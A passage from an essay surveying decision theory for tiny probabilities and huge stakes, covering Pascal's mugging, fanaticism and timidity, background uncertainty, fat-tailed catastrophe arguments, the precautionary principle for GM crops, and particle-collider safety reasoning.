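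Yudkowsky argues that even if the stranger's story is incredible, its probability cannot easily be small enough to offset the number of deaths threatened. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, the initial probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. If the story takes a million bits, its probability is about 1 in 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰. But even 3↑↑4, which is far smaller than the stranger's number, has 3.6 trillion digits, so the expected number of deaths is still far beyond anything else at stake. A few more bits are enough to describe a vastly larger number, so the stranger can always raise the threat faster than the probability falls.

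Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay, and he would have doubted his own understanding of rationality before accepting that they should. He worried about an AI that calculated this way and had no instinct to stop.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging*, with smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers a reward tomorrow. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every further happy day as much as the last. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days. Multiplying the two gives an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

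Pascal could have kept his wallet by trusting larger promises less. He does this early in the dialogue, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. However, this protects him against every promise only if his trust shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow, so that a reward ten times as large is at most a tenth as credible. Fat tails have the same boundary at an exponent of 1. Leaving aside the reply that an opposite promise may be just as likely, Pascal needs either a reason for his trust to fall that fast or a different rule for making decisions.

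### A chain of attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty does not depend on muggers or on maximising expected value. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers further swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

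| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade looks good, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond.

The person can accept the whole chain and conclude that any sure good, however great, is worse than some minute chance of a sufficiently greater one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and most later writers call it fanaticism. Or the person can refuse a trade somewhere along the chain. This is timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Otherwise the person must accept each trade as an improvement and still deny that the last ticket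 is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

There is no fourth response, because if some larger prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, the devil's offers can go from certainty to any chance above zero in a finite number of steps. If transitivity also holds, the final ticket must be better than the first, which is fanaticism. The factor of ten and the 0.1% are only illustrative.

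Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, which has a large literature of its own. The usual objection is that someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, would pay for a series of trades that ends with the ticket they started with. The other two responses need more attention because people who worry about catastrophes usually adopt one of them, often without noticing.

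The trilemma also applies to losses. Someone who is fanatical about losses would accept a certain disaster to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently worse one. Someone who is timid about them would sometimes prefer a chance of a vast loss to a very slightly higher chance of a modest one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses harder to believe, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. Weitzman's floor under consumption is a form of timidity about losses.

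### What timidity costs

A raffle shows what the timid have to accept. The first ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins it saves 1,000 lives. A second ticket wins in the same draws, but saves 10,000 lives in 99% of them and 999 in the rest. A third, with the same odds, saves 100,000 or 998. If it wins, each new ticket will almost certainly save ten times as many lives as the one before, and at worst one fewer. After 1,000 such swaps, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks no prize can justify a drop from 10% to 9.9% has to reject at least one of the swaps, even though each looks excellent.

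The most common form of timidity is the view that value, or utility (its usefulness in making decisions), has an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than 10 billion happy days, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of anything is worth at most a millionth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. But with a limit of 10²⁰ days, he would still hand it over.

Ordinary caution about risk can't replace a limit. If Pascal squares every probability before using it, 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10⁻³², but the mugger can offset this by adding sixteen zeros to the promised reward.

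The main difficulty with a limit is that an action's worth depends on how much good exists elsewhere. If distant galaxies already contain enough happiness to bring the universe near the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. A limit can also bring back the focus on remote possibilities that it was meant to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was equally good. If the historians are right, the world is near the limit and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people, and only if a far-fetched theory about a horrible past is true, could then be better.

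The other popular form of timidity is to discount small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people treat very small chances as zero, and Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 as "Nicolausian discounting". This approach has the same problem with the shuffled cards. Beckstead and Thomas fix it much as in the test for Case A, by applying the threshold to the best and worst tails of a distribution. They use outcomes in the tails only to break ties.

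The repaired version still has an abrupt cutoff at the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, the devil's first 13,808 trades are improvements and the 13,809th is a grave mistake, though its terms are the same. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives, if its probability is just below the threshold, is no better than a chance of creating one happy life with a probability just above it. At probabilities just above the threshold, the discounter is as willing as any fanatic to give up a sure good for a long shot.

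### Small chances and small changes in chances

Both forms of timidity have a more practical weakness, which *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) illustrates with two choices. In the first, a person can take either a sure benefit worth 1 or a 2-in-a-billion chance of a benefit worth a billion. In the second, the person already has a roughly even chance of getting the billion, and can either add 1 to the result whatever happens or raise the chance of the billion from 49.9999999% to 50.0000001%.

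The long shot has an expected value of 2 in both choices. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million will refuse it in the first choice. In the second, every outcome has a probability of nearly a half, so the same person has nothing to ignore and will take it. Yet anyone who thinks it fanatical to take the long shot in the first choice will probably think the same about the second.

A limit on utility may not help with the second choice either. If the good outcome is close to the upper limit and the bad one close to a lower limit, a modest sure improvement adds almost no utility to either, while a small shift in probability from the bad outcome to the good one still matters. Tarsney credits Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel with related observations about discounting.

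Tarsney argues that nearly all practical cases resemble the second choice. A voter's candidate has some middling chance of winning, which one more vote raises slightly. Humanity has some chance of extinction that is neither zero nor one, and a donation might lower it slightly. A discounter could instead apply the threshold to the change in probability, ignoring any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference. Tarsney rejects this, arguing that people should care how well things turn out, not how much of the result is their own doing. The 5% risk in Case C still counts in full if a discounter ignores only improbable outcomes, but ignoring tiny changes in probability can remove the reason for almost every individual effort to reduce that risk.

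Tarsney proves that a general ban on fanaticism, covering both kinds of choice, conflicts with three modest principles: that preferences do not run in circles, that any outcome could be better or worse, and that we should prefer options that are clearly superior. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a middle position, in which taking the long shot is rationally permitted but not required.

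### What fanaticism costs

A fanatic can always construct a game like the one in the St. Petersburg paradox. The prizes only have to grow fast enough that a 1 in 2 chance of the first is better than some starting good, a 1 in 4 chance of the second is better than getting the first for certain, a 1 in 8 chance of the third is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. The game is then better than any prize it offers, so a fanatic would give back whatever they had won to play again. This result does not depend on calculating expected values, and Beckstead and Thomas regard it as a serious mark against fanaticism.

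Fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager about God. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than 100 good years for sure, the same chance of eternal life must be better too, since eternal life is at least as good as any finite one. Only proof that the reward is impossible could change the fanatic's mind.

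People who merely suspect that fanaticism is right face a version of the same problem. One proposal for handling moral uncertainty is to weigh each moral theory by its probability, as one would with uncertain facts. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that this proposal is fanatical in the same way as expected value theory. A small credence in a theory with enormous stakes can outweigh a large credence in a moderate one.

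### Tarsney's two theorems

In an earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), Tarsney looked for a weaker rule that would still follow expected value in ordinary cases without requiring anyone to pay the mugger. The rule is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance.

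Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second has any chance of paying $2, so the second dominates the first even though it pays nothing on heads. Hardly any decision theorist thinks it rational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that avoiding dominated options is the only requirement, so any option that no other option dominates is permissible.

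The rule seems far too lenient, since by itself it does not even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total good in the world never face such choices in isolation, because they are also deeply uncertain about how much good the world contains apart from what they do.

This background uncertainty affects how a gamble compares with doing nothing. Suppose the gamble has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. For any level of total value, the gamble can raise the world to that level if the background falls short by up to two lives, and can drop the world below it if the background exceeds it by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching the level unless background values in that range are much less likely than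 those in the second. If it does so at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

The difficulty arises at the low end of the background distribution, where lower values are less and less likely, making the first range less likely than its width suggests. In a normal distribution, the proportional rate of this decline grows without limit, so the gamble always loses at low enough values. In a Laplace distribution, which falls exponentially on both sides of a central peak, the rate is constant, and the gamble dominates even if the 95% range of the background extends only about six lives either way.

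A 2020 draft of *Exceeding Expectations* calls the general result the Sufficiency Theorem. It compares an option's upside with its downside, each measured in expected value. In the example, these are 1 life and half a life, a ratio of 2. The option is certain to dominate if this ratio exceeds the largest factor by which the height of the background curve changes over the range of possible payoffs, which is three lives wide in the example. More background uncertainty stretches and flattens the curve, bringing that factor closer to 1. If the tails are exponential or heavier, any option with a higher expected value will dominate once there is enough uncertainty.

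The other result, the Necessity Theorem, limits this for Pascalian gambles. For one option to dominate another, its upside must raise the chance of reaching some level by more than its downside lowers the chance of reaching any level. A long shot with probability *p* cannot raise any of these chances by more than *p*, however large the prize, so below some probability, a larger prize cannot make it dominant.

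The same draft works through two gambles, each with a 50% risk of causing one death. The background's 95% range extends 500 lives in either direction.

| Possible gain | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate, Laplace background | Chance needed to dominate, Cauchy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |

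Dominance is almost as demanding as expected value for the ordinary gamble. Under the Laplace background, it requires people to take the more Pascalian gamble only if the chance is at least twelve times as high.

In these theorems, wider background uncertainty strengthens the case for the long shot, as long as the tails do not fall too fast, but the tails need not be fat. Tarsney calls tails "large" if they fall exponentially or more slowly, which includes the Laplace distribution, whose tails are thin in the sense used for losses above. The Cauchy distribution has fat tails, a power law with exponent 1, and in both rows it makes dominance slightly harder.

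### Where the threshold lies

If the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution and the prize is much larger than that uncertainty, the long shot dominates a sure thing when its probability of success exceeds about 3*s*/*R*. Here *s* is the number of lives the sure thing saves, and *R* is the distance from the middle of the background's 95% range to either end.

Suppose the sure thing saves one life. The long shot then needs a chance of about 0.6% if *R* is 500 lives, and about 1 in 2.7 billion if *R* is 8 billion. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) reports Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people. For someone whose uncertainty about the universe is on that scale, the threshold is 3 × 10⁻²³. Such a person would have to choose a 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing the loss in Case B over saving one person for sure, or even 300.

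Under Tarsney's rule, whether Bostrom's mugger succeeds depends on what his victim cares about and how uncertain the victim is about it. Pascal cares only about his own happy days. If his uncertainty about them extends 30,000 days either way, about 82 years, he may keep his wallet unless the mugger's chance of delivering is above 1 in 10,000. An altruist who gave the mugger the same 10⁻¹⁶ chance, and whose uncertainty about the world exceeded about a trillion human lifetimes, would have to pay. The rule stops the mugger from winning by repeatedly raising his promise, because no promise is large enough once his chance of delivering is below the victim's threshold. But his chance of delivering on the first offer may already be above it.

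The rule was intended to reduce the influence of remote possibilities, but it also depends on the least likely, worst outcomes in the background distribution. If there is a level below which the world cannot fall, saving one life for sure guarantees a result at least one life above that level. A long shot does not guarantee this, so it cannot dominate, however wide the uncertainty.

Critics have mostly attacked the rule for demanding too little. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to leave a choice unsettled whenever neither option dominates, and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. Background uncertainty removes much of this problem in everyday cases by making the rule closely follow expected value. Russell objects to the rule's treatment of Pascalian cases and calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because accepting the long shot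 is still permissible below the threshold. Under the rule, a person who gives everything to the mugger makes no mistake.

### Wilkinson's argument and Russell's reply

Hayden Wilkinson used background uncertainty to make what is probably the best-known argument for fanaticism. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than a sure thing, however large the prize. But the chooser may also be uncertain about something the choice cannot affect, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has suitable tails, including it makes the long shot dominate the sure thing, so the long shot must be better.

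But suppose archaeologists then found out exactly how well those people had lived. Events thousands of years ago should not affect which of two present options is better, so whatever the archaeologists found, the long shot would again be no better than the sure thing. An opponent of fanaticism therefore has to call the long shot better today while knowing that any discovery would reverse that judgement. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

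Russell replies that the argument's premises contradict one another. One premise, a reflection principle, is that if A would be no better than B whatever one learned, then A is no better than B now. Suppose there are two separate St. Petersburg games whose prizes are happy lives, and the second pays one life more than the first at every stage. The second game is better because it dominates the first. But anyone who learned what the second game paid would learn that it was some finite number of lives, and for a fanatic the unplayed first game is better than any finite number. The reflection principle therefore implies that the second game is no better than the first now, which contradicts dominance. So anyone who accepts dominance and the reflection principle, which Wilkinson used to defend fanaticism, must reject fanaticism.

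Limiting the reflection principle to questions with finitely many answers would remove the contradiction, but it would also block Wilkinson's argument. That argument needs a background with infinitely many possible values, because a long shot can't dominate a sure thing if the background has a worst case.

A similar problem affects the claim that distant galaxies should not matter, which Beckstead and Thomas use against timidity. Russell compares a St. Petersburg game that yields 2, 4, 8, ... lives with one that yields 1, 3, 7, ... lives at the same odds. The first is plainly better. If distance never matters, two copies of the better game, one here and one in a remote galaxy, must be better than two copies of the worse one. But with one extra coin toss, Russell links the two worse games so that one yields a single life whenever the other yields one less than twice the better game's prize.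 Together they yield exactly as many lives as two copies of the better game, however the coins land.

These results weaken the arguments for fanaticism more than they support any alternative. The contradictions all involve games with infinitely many outcomes, and versions of the same principles for finite cases still support fanaticism. For example, Russell proves that a finite reflection principle, the irrelevance of known distant facts and some technical assumptions together imply fanaticism about gains, losses or both.

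In an example from Russell that bears directly on catastrophes, the utility of *n* happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ. As *n* rises, utility approaches zero but never reaches it, so a person with this utility function is cautious about gains, and no gain is large enough to make them fanatical. If we extend the formula to negative *n*, for lives worse than nothing, utility is about −1,000 at −10 and about −1 million at −20. It has no lower limit, so the same person is fanatical about losses. Weitzman's formula without a floor has the same shape when risk aversion is 2, with the logarithm of consumption in place of the number of lives.

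### A rescue that everyone would choose

A newer argument does not rely on infinite games. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* imagines a captain who can either sail to a small island threatened by a volcano, and be certain of reaching it, or try for a more populous one with little chance of reaching it. Suppose the small island has one inhabitant, the large one has 2 million, and the chance of reaching the large one is one in a million. Suppose also that nobody knows who is on which island, and that every arrangement of people across the islands is equally likely.

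Each person has a 1 in 2 million chance of being the one who survives if the captain heads for the small island, and about a 1 in a million chance of surviving if the captain heads for the large one. Heading for the large island therefore seems better for everyone, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Learning who lives where should not change which choice is better, since it does not matter which individuals the captain saves. The same reasoning works for any chance of success above zero if the large island has enough people.

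This argument is harder to resist than the mugger's arithmetic because it doesn't assume that the value of a single life can be unlimited or that people should be neutral about risk. Someone who discounts small probabilities has to ignore, on behalf of the group, a chance that every member would want the captain to take. But the argument applies only to rescues, and Kowalczyk acknowledges that it has serious problems when infinitely many people are involved.

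Kowalczyk also explains why fanatics might still decline most long shots. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, more than the one life the donor could save for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so the donor cannot tell which option is better, even if fanaticism is true.

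## The same arguments applied to other dangers: which objections hit which argument

If an unknown tail justifies great caution about climate change, the same reasoning might justify stopping every new technology. Weitzman raised this worry in 2009, asking whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted that he had no full answer. Critics object that the argument proves too much, because if it were sound, it would equally support conclusions that nobody accepts. We can test this objection by applying the argument to dangers about which people already have a view.

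Weitzman listed seven dangers whose worst cases might compare with climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, "runaway computer systems" and strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. We can use his theorem to distinguish these dangers by how much prior knowledge and how much data we have about each, because both make a tail thinner.

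Prior knowledge counts against a catastrophe from genetically modified crops. Today's wild plants are the product of natural selection among countless combinations of genes, so a crop altered to suit farmers is unlikely to displace them. Engineers can also add genes that stop a crop from reproducing.

Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so they can use data to estimate the risk of an impact. An impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years has a 2 in a million chance of happening in the next two centuries. That is thousands of times smaller than the 1% chance Weitzman gave to warming of more than 20°C.

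Asteroids also show that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss need not produce an absurd conclusion. If such an impact killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 80 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the American figure that Weitzman used elsewhere, removing the risk would be worth about $800 million a year, which the world could easily afford. The example also shows that the test of dropping tiny probabilities has a weakness, since its result depends on the time period used. A cut-off of one in a million would exclude the asteroid risk if applied to the probability per year, but not if applied to the probability per century.

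Weitzman did not assess runaway computer systems in this way. Nordhaus, his main critic, mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the events that justify attention to tails, but did not assess it either. Weitzman's reasons for exempting crops and asteroids do not easily apply to runaway computer systems. There is no record of such events to count, as there is for asteroids, and no long process of selection has already tried something similar, as it has for crops.

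### One technology, two verdicts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors also reasoned from fat tails, but reached the opposite verdict on genetically modified crops. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* defends the rule that nobody should take an action suspected of threatening severe, widespread harm unless they are nearly certain it is safe. To avoid forbidding everything, the paper limits the rule to harm that is both fat-tailed and systemic, meaning it can spread through the whole system.

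The rule does not apply to crossing the road, because one pedestrian's fatal mistake does not cause others to make it. It does not apply to small-scale nuclear power either. An accident can be severe, but the damage stays local and scientists have studied it extensively, so ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is enough. Taleb and his co-authors would apply the rule to nuclear power on a large enough scale. They exempt vaccines and limited use of antibiotics.

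The local limit matters more when the tail is fatter. In Case A, the power law with exponent 1, limiting the death toll to 1 million instead of 8 billion lowers the expected loss per disaster from 16,900 deaths to 7,900. With an exponent of 0.5, it lowers the expected loss from 5.7 million deaths to about 62,000. A fat-tailed danger that stays local can therefore be an ordinary problem for engineers and insurers.

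Taleb and his co-authors argue that genetically modified crops meet both conditions. The crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and almost everyone eats them. In 2014 they made up nearly 90% of American corn. Traditional breeding makes gradual changes, and bad ones die out locally. Genetic modification, such as moving a gene from a fish to a tomato, skips that process, and farmers then plant the modified crops over huge areas at once.

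Both accounts rely on the long record of evolution, but they differ on whether that evidence applies to genetic engineering. Weitzman suggests that many small natural mutations may be comparable to one large artificial change. Taleb and his co-authors say the two are not comparable, because a natural mutation has to survive generations of competition before it becomes common. Both accounts derive the shape of the tail from a judgement about biology, without fitting a severity distribution to data on crops.

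The 2014 paper answers the complaint that its authors are not biologists by comparing them to an expert on roulette odds, whom nobody would ask whether he is a carpenter. That is a good answer when the odds are known, but here the dispute is about whether engineered genes can do worldwide damage. The mathematics of fat tails describes what follows if they can, but cannot establish that they can. Anyone calling the harm from AI fat-tailed would likewise first have to show that AI can do such damage.

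*GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (Lusk, 2014) takes up a criticism by the writer Stuart Hayashi, who compares the argument to an experiment without a control, since what matters is how much riskier modified crops are than crops produced in other ways. The criticism is partly unfair, because Taleb and his co-authors do compare genetic engineering with traditional breeding. But they assert the difference in tails without measuring it. They also count planting single crops over large areas as a possible global danger in itself, and that part of the risk would remain after a ban on genetic engineering.

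### Infinite harm and repeated risks

Taleb and his co-authors make a second, Pascalian argument. They treat the harm of extinction as infinite because extinction is permanent. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This argument doesn't depend on a fat tail. If the loss were capped at 8 billion deaths instead, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would mean a finite 800,000 expected deaths.

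Treating ruin as infinitely harmful also undermines the paper's own exemptions. The paper exempts scratching one's nose, even though small causes can have large effects, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. But surviving a trillion trials shows only that the chance of disaster in each is probably below about 3 in a trillion. If the harm is infinite, any chance above zero gives the same infinite expected harm as a 50% chance. According to the paper, a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "is not quite worrisome". That is sensible only if the harm is finite, but then benefits count again, and the ban on modified crops has to be justified by comparing harms and benefits.

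Their argument from repetition is better. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin looks acceptable if taken once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, rising to 99% after 46,000 times. The calculation doesn't require a fat tail or an infinite loss. Repeating the risk makes a small probability of ruin large, which supports the third argument, that catastrophe has an ordinary probability.

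The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If each repetition carried half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000, however many repetitions there were. The argument is strongest against a general policy of accepting every 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, and weakest against a one-off decision.

Taleb and his co-authors are also right that a short record of safety proves little, which they illustrate with a player who has survived one round of Russian roulette. Thirty years without harm would make an annual chance of ruin above about 10% implausible, but would be unsurprising if the chance were 1%. But this is true of anything new, so it gives no particular reason to worry about modified crops.

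### Colliders and flawed safety arguments

The argument from fat-tailed harm does not apply to particle colliders, because the feared loss has only one possible size. Critics worried that the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, or the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might create strange matter or a black hole that would consume the Earth.

The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. A safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Geneva collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

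Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such figures hold only if the argument behind them is sound. The full probability has two parts:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose a report gives a one in a billion probability of disaster. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, the probability that the report is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the reported one.

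Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The Brookhaven analysis has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. It did turn out to have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate, below one in a trillion a year, was even more reassuring, though it too could contain a mistake.

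Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They know of no good basis for such a low figure and conclude that the collider needed further analysis.

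That conclusion depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed, and nobody has evidence for that number. If it is 1%, the expected loss is 6,500 deaths. If it is one in a billion, because a mistake in a proof of safety is no reason to expect danger, the expected loss is less than a thousandth of a death. The best response is to add independent arguments, as the physicists did. They argued that the black holes would decay. Any that did not decay would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger from charged black holes. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars would show that the black holes grow too slowly to matter. If each of the three arguments had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion.

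The collider argument still holds if we count only the people now alive, because the calculation never included anyone else. It may fail if we ignore very small probabilities, since a cutoff of one in a million would exclude a risk of 1.5 in 10 million. Someone can therefore take collider risks seriously without giving any weight to future generations, but has to accept reasoning from such small probabilities. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, considers this reasonable and compares it with the physicist Arthur Compton's concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million.

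The possibility that an argument is flawed matters much less for larger probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, and that it would lower an estimate close to certainty. This possibility doesn't strengthen the case of someone who already puts the risk from AI at 5%, but it does count against anyone who dismisses that risk using a figure such as one in a billion derived from a single argument.

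### Would caution stop everything?

Nordhaus warned, in a passage Rendall quotes, that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would drown "in a sea of anxiety". The warning is justified if ignorance is the only reason for believing in a fat tail. A new kitchen appliance has no long safety record, and nobody can prove a limit on the harm it might do. If that were enough reason to believe in a fat tail, new appliances would call for as much caution as engineered viruses.

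Weitzman called this guilt by association. He counted only about half a dozen serious candidates. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, he said, so whether a long tail is a problem depends on how fast the probability falls compared with how fast the harm grows. Most decisions also expose only a small part of the world's welfare to loss.

In effect, this reply adds a premise to the fat-tail argument that there must be a credible way for the harm to become global. Pandemics meet this condition, but appliances don't. Rendall uses a similar condition, noting that climate change has a well-understood causal mechanism and few other dangers do. He accepts that technology may add to their number. If it does, he would rather conclude that technological development has become too dangerous than that the principle is too strict.

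The objection succeeds against the Pascalian argument, because every technology has some conceivable chance of ending the world. It doesn't affect the argument from a sizeable probability, because very few technologies have anything like a 5% chance of killing everyone, and acting only on chances that large would leave nearly all technologies unrestricted. It also doesn't affect an argument based on a severity distribution fitted to past losses, because the data limit what anyone can claim.

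A low threshold for concern can still be above zero. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That is close to the limit that Ord and colleagues derived from 1,000 expected deaths. Both limits are extremely strict, but people could still use kitchen appliances under either one.

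### Would caution cost everything?

Another objection is that society would have to spend without limit to prevent a catastrophe. The Pascalian argument has this consequence when the stake is infinite, and the fat-tail argument has it when nothing limits the loss and the tail is fat enough. The objection also applies to Taleb and his co-authors, who say that society should avoid ruin "at all costs".

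Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay 100% of output. If the loss is finite, the amount worth paying shrinks as the probability does. This is always true of the argument from a sizeable probability, but the amount can still be huge. In Weitzman's formula for the value of removing a risk of ruin, with λ at 100, removing a 5% risk would be worth up to 83% of consumption. A critic who thinks 83% is far too high is disagreeing about λ or the probability, and has not shown that the argument leads to unlimited payment.

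*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if each would be worth averting on its own. The importance of removing one danger also depends on which others remain. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%. Defenders of all three arguments therefore have to compare dangers instead of presenting each as if it were the only one.

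### Precautions and benefits with tails of their own

Weitzman asked how the tail of climate change compares with the tails of its proposed solutions, including nuclear power, storing carbon on the ocean floor and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). This is a more serious difficulty for the fat-tail argument than the worry about progress, because even if the danger has a fat tail, that doesn't settle the decision when the alternative has one too.

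Expected losses can be compared if they are finite. Suppose a technology causes a Case A disaster once in 100 uses, while a safeguard prevents these disasters but causes one itself once in 200 uses. If the loss is capped at 8 billion deaths, the safeguard lowers the expected loss from 169 deaths per use to about 84, even though the two tails have the same shape. Without the cap, both expected losses are infinite, so comparing them gives no reason to choose the safeguard.

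Taleb and his co-authors try to avoid the problem by removing threats instead of adding new interventions, which may have unforeseen effects. They reject the claim that modified crops are needed to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and point out that the United States burns over 40% of its corn as ethanol. Preferring removal is reasonable when the old way of doing things was safe. But giving something up can also make a tail fatter, since a country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal.

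Very large benefits are easier to deal with if they consist of wealth. In Weitzman's welfare formula with risk aversion of 2, halving today's consumption lowers utility by 1, and raising it without limit adds only 1. So if ruin is even slightly more likely than success, no economic gain could make up for it. But technologies that save lives or prevent other catastrophes have benefits as large as the harms, and anyone arguing for caution has to count them.

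The same objection applies to the argument from a sizeable probability, but there it can be answered with evidence. The argument's third premise requires an action that lowers the probability enough to be worth taking. If a safeguard against a 5% risk creates a 2% risk of the same loss, the net reduction of three percentage points has to be large enough to justify the safeguard. The Pascalian argument can't be defended this way as long as every precaution has some tiny chance of causing an equally enormous loss.

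### Stakes that anyone can raise

Almost everyone thinks that multiplying the probability by the stake gives the wrong answer when the stake is something a stranger has promised. The Pascalian argument is vulnerable to such promises because its stake can be purely imaginary.

A fitted severity distribution doesn't let anyone raise the stakes while keeping the probability fixed, because it assigns a probability to each size of loss. In Case A, a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely. Even then, if the tail exponent is 1 or below, ever larger losses dominate the expected loss unless there is a cap. In Case C the stake is already everyone alive, and mentioning trillions of future people doesn't strengthen the argument.

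Taleb and his co-authors answer a related challenge from critics, who said that if absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, people should act as though the Loch Ness monster exists. They reply that the monster could do harm only in Loch Ness, so their principle would not apply. But a critic could say that the monster carries a plague. To reject that story, Taleb and his co-authors would have to say that it is too implausible to consider, and their claim that any genuine risk of ruin counts does not establish how implausible a story must be before it can be rejected.

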